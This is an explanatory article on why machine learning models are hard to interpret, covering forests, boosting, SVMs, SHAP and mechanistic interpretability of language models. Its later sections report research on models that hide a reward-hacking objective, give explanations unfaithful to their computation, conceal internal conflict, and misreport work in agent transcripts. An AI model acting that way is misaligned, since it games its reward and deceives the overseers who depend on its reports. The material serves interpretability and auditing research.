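In Breiman's tests, a forest cut the error in recognising printed letters from 12.4% for a single tree to 3.4%. The gain varied a lot between datasets, and for diabetes the error fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

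Suppose a forest has 500 trees, each ten questions deep. A prediction takes 5,000 comparisons, and the forest has up to 500 × 2¹⁰ = 512,000 leaves. People can read every tree, and each question is about a named feature. But if 260 trees vote to refuse a loan and 240 vote to grant it, no single path explains the refusal, because the 260 trees may have reached it through many different combinations of answers.

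In principle, a program could merge the forest into one tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on through the forest. Merging two trees would give about a million leaves, and merging three about a billion. Many of these leaves could be removed because their conditions contradict each other, but the merged tree could still be far too large to store.

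Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, investigated whether the size of the trees or their number makes tree ensembles hard to interpret. They used the four computational questions that Barceló and colleagues had asked about single models, such as how few features would have to change to reverse a decision. For all four, tree ensembles fall into the same complexity classes as multilayer networks. Limiting the trees to a small fixed size doesn't help, but limiting their number usually does, because a program can then try every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 1,024 leaves each have about a billion combinations, which a computer can check, but 500 such trees have 1,024⁵⁰⁰. Limiting the number of trees doesn't help with finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction, because that is already hard for one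 tree.

By this measure, an analyst who wants an ensemble that is easier to explain should grow a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones. But the results are for the worst case, and real forests can be repetitive. According to *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Chipman and colleagues observed in 1998 that many trees in a forest differ by only a few nodes. They proposed grouping similar trees and showing people a typical tree from each group.

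### Boosted trees

In boosting, the program grows the trees one after another, and each new tree predicts the errors that remain. The prediction is a sum of small corrections:

F(x) = b + η t₁(x) + η t₂(x) + … + η t_M(x)

Here b is a starting value (such as the average rent), t₁ to t_M are the trees, and η (eta) is a small number that keeps each correction small. Suppose a flat's actual rent is 1,000 and the average is 800, so the first error is 200. The first tree puts the flat in a leaf whose flats have an average error of 150. If η is 0.1, the prediction rises by 15 to 815, leaving an error of 185 for the next tree to correct.

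Each tree in a forest predicts the target by itself, but a boosted tree is hard to interpret without the trees before it. A value of −3 in a leaf of the 400th tree means only that the first 399 trees predicted slightly too much for the flats that reach that leaf.

However, if every tree asks only one question, people can read the whole model. Take these four trees, with η already included in their values:

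| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the area above 60 square metres? | +100 | −100 |
| Is the distance above 5 kilometres? | −40 | +40 |
| Is the area above 80 square metres? | +60 | −20 |
| Is the area above 40 square metres? | +20 | −60 |

Three of the trees depend only on area, so they add up to a single step-shaped curve:

| Area in square metres | Total correction |
|---|---|
| Up to 40 | −180 |
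| Above 40, up to 60 | −100 |
| Above 60, up to 80 | +100 |
| Above 80 | +180 |

If the starting value is 800, the predicted rent for a flat of 70 square metres at 3 kilometres is 800 + 100 + 40 = 940. A thousand more one-question trees would add steps to the two graphs but would not require a third. This is a generalized additive model, even though a boosting program built it.

A tree two questions deep can combine two features, so plotting the sum of many such trees may require a surface for each pair of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, which is a lot to inspect but possible. A tree ten questions deep can combine ten features, and nobody can draw the joint effect of that many.

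Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) use this. The program trains small trees on one feature at a time and may add terms for a few chosen pairs of features. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, it went through the features up to 200 times, so a model with ten features could contain 2,000 trees and still consist of ten graphs, plus at most two for pairs. Across the study's 216 datasets, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were the most accurate methods for predicting numbers, while EBMs had only a slight advantage in predicting classes. The study tested only interpretable methods, so it doesn't show how much accuracy EBMs lose compared with ordinary boosted trees.

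### Support vector machines

A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary. If a straight boundary can separate them, training chooses the one furthest from the nearest training examples. These examples, called support vectors, alone determine where the boundary lies.

Because real classes seldom separate so neatly, the analyst can add products of the original features, such as x₁² and x₁x₂. Breiman noted that including products of up to four features turns 30 features into about 40,000. On handwritten digits from postal codes, a support vector machine with such products had an error rate of 4.1%, compared with 5.1% for a neural network designed for the same data and 6.2% for a random forest.

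Nobody could make sense of 40,000 weights, and the program doesn't normally calculate them. Instead it uses a kernel K(u, v), a function that measures how similar two cases are. The prediction is

f(x) = b + α₁y₁K(x₁, x) + α₂y₂K(x₂, x) + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the support vectors, each y is +1 or −1 depending on that example's class, and each α (alpha) is a weight from training. A positive total means one class and a negative total the other. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

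Suppose a support vector machine predicts whether seedlings will survive at a given temperature. Its three support vectors are a seedling that survived at 20 degrees, with a weight of 1, and two that died at 10 and 30 degrees, with weights of 0.5 each. If b is −0.25 and K is e^(−d²/50), where d is the difference in degrees, the total is 0.61 at 20 degrees and −0.61 at both 10 and 30. Warming a seedling from 10 to 20 degrees raises the total by about 1.2, and warming it from 20 to 30 lowers it by the same amount, so no single weight for temperature could produce both changes.

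With temperature as the only feature, people could still plot the curve. If the machine also used humidity, the Gaussian kernel would multiply a factor for temperature by a factor for humidity. The effect of warming would then depend on how close the humidity was to that of each support vector, so no single curve could show the effect of temperature. The weights belong to particular seedlings in the training data, not to features.

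This changes completely with a linear kernel, which multiplies the matching features of two cases and adds the results. Suppose there are two support vectors, (3, 1) in the positive class and (1, 2) in the negative class. Training gives both a weight of 0.4 and sets b to −1:

f(x) = −1 + 0.4(3x₁ + x₂) − 0.4(x₁ + 2x₂) = −1 + 0.8x₁ − 0.4x₂

A support vector machine with a linear kernel computes an ordinary weighted sum of its input features, so its users can ignore the support vectors. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* describes support vector machines as "much opaquer" than tree ensembles. This may well be true of a machine with a Gaussian kernel and thousands of support vectors, but it is false when the kernel is linear and the features are few and familiar.

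### The disputed families

A nearest-neighbour model stores the training data, finds the k cases most similar to the new one, and averages their outcomes or counts their votes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* classes it as interpretable because people also judge new cases by similar past ones, and because users can inspect the neighbours. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* gives similar reasons and adds that people can see each feature's influence in the similarity measure. However, it classes the model only as algorithmically transparent, and its tests included models with up to 100 neighbours.

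A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel is labelled a black box and k-nearest neighbours is labelled interpretable, although both compare a new case with stored ones. If k is 5, a user can look at all five neighbours, whereas a support vector machine may add up small contributions from thousands of stored cases. The contrast is weaker if k is 100. Looking at the neighbours also doesn't show why they count as similar, which is hard to work out if the distance combines hundreds of measurements.

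Gaussian processes are missing from the lists of 2018, 2019 and 2026. A Gaussian process predicts a number with a measure of its uncertainty, and the number is usually a weighted sum of similarities to all the training cases. It therefore has the same problem as a support vector machine, and a linear kernel solves it in the same way. The 2025 survey's "Bayesian models" would strictly include Gaussian processes, but "Bayesian" describes how a model handles uncertainty, which has little to do with whether people can follow it.

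Naive Bayes is easier to interpret than its place in the 2026 classification suggests. Suppose one email in five is spam, so the odds of spam are 1:4. The word "invoice" appears in 30% of spam and 10% of other emails, so its presence multiplies the odds by 3. An unknown sender is four times as common in spam as in other emails, which multiplies the odds by 4. An email with both has odds of 12:4, or a 75% chance of being spam. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the model works like a scoring system. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* doesn't class naive Bayes as decomposable, but does acknowledge that people can directly assess what each feature contributes.

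The model is called naive because it assumes that the features are independent within each class. If "invoice" and "payment" always appear together, it counts the same evidence twice. The resulting probability can be badly exaggerated, even though people can follow every step of the calculation.

A Bayesian network can represent such dependence with arrows between variables, for example from diseases to symptoms. Each variable has a table of probabilities, with a row for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. A symptom with three possible causes needs 8 rows, but one with 20 needs more than a million. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* counts these networks as interpretable but says that overly complex variables can make them uninterpretable. Calling a network interpretable seems right if it is small and a doctor can check its arrows. In a large one, a program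 may have to account for a vast number of combinations of values of unobserved variables to make a single prediction.

Stacked models feed the predictions of several models into another model that combines them. A final formula of 0.6 × forest + 0.4 × support vector machine is easy to read, but the two models that produce its inputs are hard to interpret. If all the members are linear regressions and the last step is a weighted sum, the whole stack is linear too.

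Combining yes-or-no decisions, however, can make explanations hard to compute, even if the models behind them are simple. Suppose a lender approves applicants only if they have at least 100 points under one rule and at most 100 under another, and both rules give the same points for each feature. To find out whether anyone could be approved, a program has to check whether any set of features adds up to exactly 100 points. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues used it to prove that explanations can be hard to compute for an ensemble of only two linear classifiers, each easy to read by itself.

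TabPFN, a series of models for tables of data, is hard to classify for another reason. It is a neural network, but like a nearest-neighbour model, it needs the training cases whenever it makes a prediction. Its developers train it in advance on artificial tables. Given a real training table and a new row, it predicts the missing value in one pass, without adjusting its weights. The weights are the same whether the table is about rents or pneumonia, so reading them could not show what the network had inferred about either. People can download the weights, but TabPFN is a black box because nobody can follow how the network uses the table.

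It matters here because it competes with boosted trees. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that its model substantially outperformed tuned tree-based models on a standard benchmark, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) says that such networks had displaced boosted trees on small and medium-sized benchmarks over the previous year. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) claims a broader lead, but reports that even the best networks of this kind had fallen behind tuned conventional models on very large tables and when the test data came from different groups or later periods than the training data. These are the developers' own reports, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) still says that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tables.

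The developers can also convert TabPFN-2.5 into a tree ensemble that is much faster and keeps most of its accuracy. The ensemble is still a black box, but it is easier to analyse.

### TreeSHAP

Tree ensembles are easier to analyse than deep networks in some ways, even though both are too complex for a person to follow. Each split in a tree tests an original feature, whereas a unit deep in a network receives its inputs from other units. An ensemble that predicts a number is also a sum or average of separate trees, so a program can analyse each tree and add up the results.

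TreeSHAP relies on both properties. It calculates Shapley values, which come from game theory and give each feature a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. A program could reveal a case's features one at a time, record how the expected prediction changes at each step, and average each feature's changes over every possible order. With 30 features, this would involve more than a billion subsets.

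In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) showed how to calculate exact Shapley values for trees in polynomial time. A tree has a limited number of leaves, and the program keeps track of how many subsets of features lead to each leaf instead of going through the subsets separately. For one dataset on kidney disease, they estimated that a general method based on sampling would have needed almost two days of processor time for the values, and more than three years for the interactions between pairs of features.

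Neural networks probably have no similarly general shortcut, because the calculation is computationally hard for them. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) studied binarized networks, a simplified kind, and found that the calculation is efficient if both the width and the sparsity are fixed, but that fixing the depth alone isn't enough.

Exact Shapley values can still leave out what people want to know. For example, a staircase light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. If all four combinations of switch positions are equally common, the average output is 0.5. With both switches up, the output is 0. Revealing the first switch's position leaves the expected output at 0.5, and revealing the second's lowers it to 0. In the reverse order, revealing the first switch causes the drop. Averaging the two orders gives each switch a value of −0.25.

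The linear model y = 1 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ also has an average of 0.5, an output of 0 with both switches up, and Shapley values of −0.25 each for that output. But moving one switch down changes the light's output to 1 and the linear model's to 0.5. The Shapley values with both switches up are exact for both models, but can't distinguish them.

Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per feature combines the feature's own effect with its interactions with other features. Their method can also calculate the interactions separately. For the light, it gives 0 for each switch alone and −0.5 for the pair, which makes the difference visible.

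The result also depends on what "expected" means. In the earlier rent example, the model is 300 + 12 × area, and every room in the data is 20 square metres. If the program uses only combinations that occur in the data, the number of rooms determines the area, so it gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. If the program combines the number of rooms in one flat with the area of another, the number of rooms gets no credit.

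Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that TreeSHAP typically uses the second definition. For tree ensembles that predict a number, the second definition is fast to compute, while the first is NP-hard when the probabilities come from a finite dataset. If the ensemble instead outputs the class that wins a vote, even the second definition is hard to compute, because the winner is not a sum of the trees' outputs. So TreeSHAP can explain exactly why a forest's average score for a loan application is 0.52, but this differs from explaining why the application fell above the 0.5 cutoff.

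The usual label for each family depends on how people typically build its models:

| Family | How it predicts | Usual label | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Averages many trees or counts their votes | Black box | Using only a few small trees |
| Boosted trees | Adds up many small corrections | Black box | Letting each tree use only one feature |
| Support vector machine | Adds up weighted similarities to support vectors | Black box | A linear kernel and familiar features |
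| Nearest neighbours | Averages the most similar stored cases or counts their votes | Interpretable | Many neighbours, or a distance nobody can interpret |
| Naive Bayes | Multiplies the odds by one factor per feature | Interpretable | Thousands of features, or obscure ones |
| Bayesian network | Combines tables of probabilities | Interpretable | Many variables with many arrows between them |
| Gaussian process | Adds up weighted similarities to all training cases | Often left out of the lists | A linear kernel would make it readable |
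| Stacked model | Combines the predictions of other models | Black box | Linear members and a weighted sum at the end |
| TabPFN | Processes the training table and the new row together in a neural network | Black box | Understanding how the network uses the table |

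## Why deep neural networks are hard to understand

Unlike a tree ensemble, a deep neural network does most of its calculations on the outputs of earlier layers, not on the original features. Rudin says deep networks tend to be too complicated to comprehend because they are "highly recursive".

### A weight of 100

A network with three layers computes y = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). Here is a small one that predicts rent from a flat's area a, in tens of square metres, and its distance d from the centre, in kilometres:

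h₁ = max(0, a − 5), h₂ = max(0, d − 2)

g = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

y = 800 + 100g

For a flat of 80 square metres at 3 kilometres, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and g is 2, which gives a predicted rent of 1,000. The last layer's only weight is 100, so the predicted rent rises by 100 for each unit of g. To find out what g stands for, a reader has to go back to the second layer, which defines g in terms of h₁ and h₂, and then to the first layer, which defines h₁ and h₂.

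Swapping the two formulas in the first layer makes h₁ depend on distance and h₂ on area. If the later layers stay the same, the weight is still 100, but the predicted rent for the same flat is now 800, and the model predicts higher rents for flats that are small and remote. Looking only at the last layer would not reveal this change.

The effect of a weight also varies from one flat to the next. In the original version, another 10 square metres adds 100 to the rent of an 80-square-metre flat at 3 kilometres, but adds nothing at 6 kilometres, because g stays at 0.

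Depth makes a network hard to understand only because of the functions between the layers. Without the three max functions, this network would be y = 800 + 100((a − 5) − (d − 2)), which simplifies to 500 + 100a − 100d. Weighted sums of weighted sums always simplify to one weighted sum, which is easy to understand, however many layers there are.

In a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers of 1,000 units each, there are 1,000¹¹, or 10³³, routes from one input to one unit in the last hidden layer. A computer can quickly add up their combined effect on a given prediction, but the total doesn't show what the steps in between did. Size is only part of the problem, since Thrun's robot-arm network was tiny and still hard to understand.

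### Inputs and internal features

The rent network starts from quantities that a tenant would understand, but an image network starts from pixels, and a language model starts from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token such as "un" might begin "unhappy", "uncle" or "unit", so a large weight on it explains little by itself, and the network has to combine it with other tokens first. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that receives the French word "contraire" as several tokens, which its early layers combine before anything related to the word's meaning becomes active.

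Training determines what the layers assemble. Researchers call a meaningful pattern of activity inside a network a "feature", but they also use that word for a model's inputs, so "internal feature" is clearer. Nobody chooses a network's internal features or names them in advance, as an analyst does with the input features of a rent model.

Lindsey and colleagues found an internal feature that became active when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same feature was active in a bibliography, just before the model gave the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6. Someone studying how the model does arithmetic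 would probably not have thought to look at bibliographies.

### Three topics in two units

Most units in trained networks respond to several things that seem unrelated. This makes the networks harder to understand than one in which each unit stands for one internal feature, such as the diagnostic network that Gallant built by hand. Researchers call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by using a combination of units for each concept instead of a single unit.

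Suppose a layer has two units and has to record whether a text is about cooking, football or law. Each topic gets a pair of activations, which are the values that the units take:

cooking = (1, 0), football = (−0.5, 0.87), law = (−0.5, −0.87)

Drawn as arrows, the three pairs point in directions 120 degrees apart. To check for a topic, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that topic's two numbers, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with 0. For a football text, the check for football gives 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1. The check for cooking gives −0.5 and the check for law gives about −0.5, so both become 0. If a text has several topics, their activations add up:

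| Topics in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cooking check | Football check | Law check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooking and football | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two units can represent three topics without error if each text is about only one of them. If a text is about two, the signals are weaker but still correct. If it is about all three, the signals cancel out, and the layer can't distinguish the text from one about none of them. Superposition is therefore worth the occasional error when the concepts seldom occur together, which is true of most concepts in a large body of text.

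Individual units are hard to interpret when a network represents more topics than it has units. For example, if a network uses two units to represent football, law and cooking, a value of −0.5 on unit 1 could mean that the text is about either football or law. If an investigator switches off unit 2 to see what it does, the network can no longer tell football from law but still recognises cooking. "Football or law" correctly describes what depends on unit 2, but it isn't a concept that anyone would have thought of.

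Large layers have far more room, because a thousand units allow only a thousand directions at exact right angles to one another but vastly more at nearly right angles. Researchers have to find the directions a network uses, because nobody supplies a list. They also don't know how much of the problem superposition causes. Lindsey and colleagues say only that people think it is part of the cause.

### From Dallas to Austin

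The engineers who build a language model know its architecture and training objective and can print every parameter and activation, but they usually don't know which computation produces a particular answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may be reproducing a similar sentence from its training data, or it may first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas. Engineers can't tell which from the output alone, because both would produce the same answer.

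Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify a trained network's computations from its parameters and activations. Lindsey and colleagues did this with attribution graphs. They trained a substitute for part of the network, replacing its ordinary units with 30 million internal features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the example of the three topics, this would mean replacing the two units with three, one for each topic. The researchers then labeled internal features based on the texts that activated them.

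For a single prompt, researchers calculated how strongly each active feature in a substitute model raised or lowered the other features and the answer. They drew the result as a graph and removed the weak connections. Where the substitute's output differed from the original model's, they put the difference into separate "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, internal features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use this shortcut as well.

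The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked the graph against the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model uses the state as an intermediate step, because the prompt still said Dallas, and a memorised sentence about Dallas would not be expected to produce the capital of California.

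Researchers found evidence that a language model can plan a rhyme before it writes the line. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model had written the first word of the next line. When the researchers injected a different final word at that point in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan ahead, or the method may have missed some of its plans.

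Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they judged what was satisfying themselves and say the share is difficult to quantify. The cases they published are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The method also doesn't explain the attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another. When the model produced the opposite of "small", one crucial step seemed to work by changing where attention took its information from, so the graph couldn't show it.

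### Spiders and ants

A newer method covers more but gives less detail. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is a transformer, like most language models. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token position, and every layer reads the list and adds to it. After the last layer, a fixed multiplication turns the list into a score for every possible next token.

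Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens to read a model's list of candidate words partway through its computation. The lens measures how small changes to the numbers at one layer affect the scores of words the model might produce then or later, and averages the effects over a thousand texts. Suppose that raising one number by 0.1 raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in one text, 0.1 in another and 0.2 in a third. The average effect is 2 per unit, so if that number is 1.5 in a new text, it contributes 3 to the score of "spider". The lens does this for every number and every token to produce a ranked list of words for each layer. The averaging is meant to pick out a number's general tendency to lead to a word, rather than its effect in one text.

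Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model that was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answered 8. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but a pattern for it appeared in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. In another test, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the answers to four questions, about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so all four computations must use the same pattern.

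Other computations don't use these patterns. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

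According to Anthropic, the patterns that the lens can read make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. With only the remaining activity, which the lens can't read, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens works poorly on concepts that take more than one token, such as "prompt injection". It gives a set of words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could be connected in several ways. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some later readings make no sense either. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will depend on the patterns.

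*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited, includes a contribution by Neel Nanda. Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies language models, and he reproduced some of the original paper's findings on a model with public weights. This reproduction matters because few outsiders can examine Claude's weights.

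### Is a partly understood network still a black box?

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* argues that people can interpret even complex deep networks in some respects. It distinguishes a mechanistic interpretation, which explains how a model's mathematical operations carry out a task, from a functional one, which explains how the model as a whole relates inputs to outputs. The spider experiment falls somewhere between the two, because it identifies an intermediate step but not the weights that lead from "spider" to 8.

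Under Rudin's definition, a model is a black box if no human can comprehend its function, and by that standard Claude is plainly still one. But if opacity is relative to a question, as Zednik held, Claude can be opaque for some questions and not for others. People now have a good answer to whether Claude uses Texas as an intermediate step when it responds to the Dallas prompt. They have no comparable answer for most other prompts, and nobody can list everything the model might do.

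Partial understanding of a network is much better for confirming that something is present than for ruling it out. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden defect, and a method finds the defect in a quarter of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds a defect, the model certainly has one. If it finds nothing, the probability of a defect falls only from 10% to about 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that finding no problem in their own graphs would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

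When a method for examining a model's internals finds something, it can reveal more than tests of the output would. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores its answers, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top readings even on unrelated prompts, such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. However, the researchers knew what to look for. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have to notice those two words among many others and guess what they meant.

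### Asking the model

People can ask a language model, unlike other networks, how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with 36 + 59. According to the attribution graph, the model used two paths, one estimating the sum at around 92 and the other computing its last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

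People learn to add that way at school, but the graph shows a different method. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add as training adjusted its weights. Nothing in training forces the model's explanation to match the method it uses.

A model's explanation of its own answer is weakest when it is written after the answer. Many models write out their reasoning first, which is called chain of thought, and each written step becomes part of the input for the next. If a model writes "the animal is a spider" and then "8", the statement about the spider may have helped produce the answer. A reader can test this by changing "spider" to "ant" in the written reasoning and letting the model continue. If the answer is still 8, it probably didn't depend on what the model had written.

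A model's written reasoning sometimes doesn't match the computation that produced its answer. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues describe, the model started from a target answer and worked backwards to a value for an intermediate step that would lead to it. The written reasoning was in the normal order, so a reader would think the answer came from the steps.

A model's text can also leave things out. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its reply with the option it had rejected. Words of contradiction, especially "BUT" in capitals, immediately appeared in the lens readings. In 88% of cases, the model still argued for the option, and its text showed no sign of the conflict. When the researchers started the reply with a factual error or an obviously wrong preference for someone else,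 the model argued for it only 3% of the time.

Other experiments support the objection that models can report on themselves. The researchers asked the model to pick a sport without naming it, and the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model reported that it had picked rugby, so its report depended on that pattern. Reports about which concept is active seem more trustworthy than reports about a procedure such as addition. Dehaene and colleagues note that people also invent explanations for their own behaviour. They suspect a similar gap between explanations and actual causes in language models, but say the evidence is still limited.

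There is also some evidence that what a model would write about a task can influence how it does the task. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on reflections about honesty that it might write if someone interrupted its work and asked for them, but not on the work itself. They then tested it by having it summarise the progress so far in transcripts where an agent had made up a software bug. After the training, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, although nobody had asked it to reflect. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The same patterns therefore seem to affect both the reflections and the behaviour. This doesn't show that any particular piece of written reasoning is accurate or complete.

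### Networks trained to be readable

If deep networks are hard to understand because each concept involves many units and each unit is involved in many concepts, training could discourage this overlap from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to do this at the AI company OpenAI. The researchers trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left, so each unit had few connections.

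They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

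The circuit for choosing a closing quotation mark has 12 parts and 9 connections. An early layer computes two values for each token. The first is positive for an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies that mark's second value to the end of the text, where it determines whether the closing mark is double or single. A person can follow this as easily as a short decision tree.

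Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose an open bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0. After ten tokens, a list inside a list has two open brackets and an average of 0.2, while a simple list has an average of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the average for the list inside a list is only 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the model should make the mistake of closing it with a single bracket.

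Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does make this mistake on long lists, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. This finding is more convincing than a plausible description of a circuit alone, because it confirmed a prediction about cases outside the original task.

These results show that parts of a deep network can be readable, but they don't provide a readable substitute for the networks in common use. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to catch up. The researchers picked three circuits because they looked simple, and explaining each by hand took about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units. The researchers also think more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

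Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later tested the weights one at a time in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't.

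Suppose that removing a weight raises the model's error by 0.010. Restoring it where the rule applies brings the increase down to 0.001, which recovers 90% of the loss, and restoring it everywhere else recovers only 10%. The rule has then captured most of what the weight does. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% where it applied and at most 25% elsewhere, and if it applied to no more than half of the text. The strictest version of the test required a weight's rule to hold up reliably over ten new samples of text:

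| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories have the same architecture, so they make the fairest comparison. The last row shows that explanations can sound right and still fail. For Pythia, 12% of the weights had a rule that worked on the text it came from, but almost none of those rules passed the strictest test. Some of the difference between the models may come from the measurement, because removing a single weight from an ordinary model seldom has much effect. Even in the best of the sparse models, 85% of the remaining weights had no short rule that passed. A rule also describes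 only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

Other designs make only part of the network readable. Rudin argues that some forms of interpretability can be built into image models without losing accuracy. Her example is the bird network with prototypes, which shows users which parts it finds alike but not why. A user who sees two grey heads side by side will probably assume that the network matched them by colour. The user can test this by recolouring the photograph, but that means explaining the network by experiment, as with any other black box.

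In a concept bottleneck model that identifies birds, the first part of the network predicts concepts that people have named, such as "grey wings" or "hooked beak", and a simple final layer predicts the species from these concepts alone. If the network wrongly finds grey wings in a photograph, an ornithologist can correct that value and see how the prediction changes.

When a network classifies images using named concepts, a concept's value can carry information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose two species of gull both have grey wings, and the network gives "grey wings" a value of 0.91 for one and 0.94 for the other. A final layer that computes 100 × (value − 0.925) gets −1.5 for the first species and +1.5 for the second, so it can tell them apart. The user sees "grey wings" in both cases and can't tell that the value also carries information about something else, perhaps the shape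 of the beak. Rounding every concept's value to 0 or 1 would remove this difference but would probably reduce accuracy. The part of the network that computes the concepts would still be an ordinary deep network, and it might be recognising grey wings from the sea in the background.

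## Why explainable AI has concentrated on deep neural networks

Explainable AI (XAI) researchers try to make the predictions of AI systems understandable to people. They could study any of the models called black boxes, including random forests and support vector machines, but most of their recent papers at the leading machine learning conferences are about neural networks. The imbalance was smaller before about 2015 and may still be smaller in applied work on tabular data.

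### Counting methods and papers

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* lists 42 methods for explaining an existing black box, along with 12 for building a transparent model instead. Sorting the 42 by the kind of model they explain gives:

| Model explained | Methods | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | 12 | Tables (9), any data (3) |
| Deep neural networks | 10 | Images (5), text (2), tables (2), any data (1) |
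| Shallow neural networks | 9 | Tables |
| Tree ensembles | 9 | Tables |
| Support vector machines | 2 | Tables |

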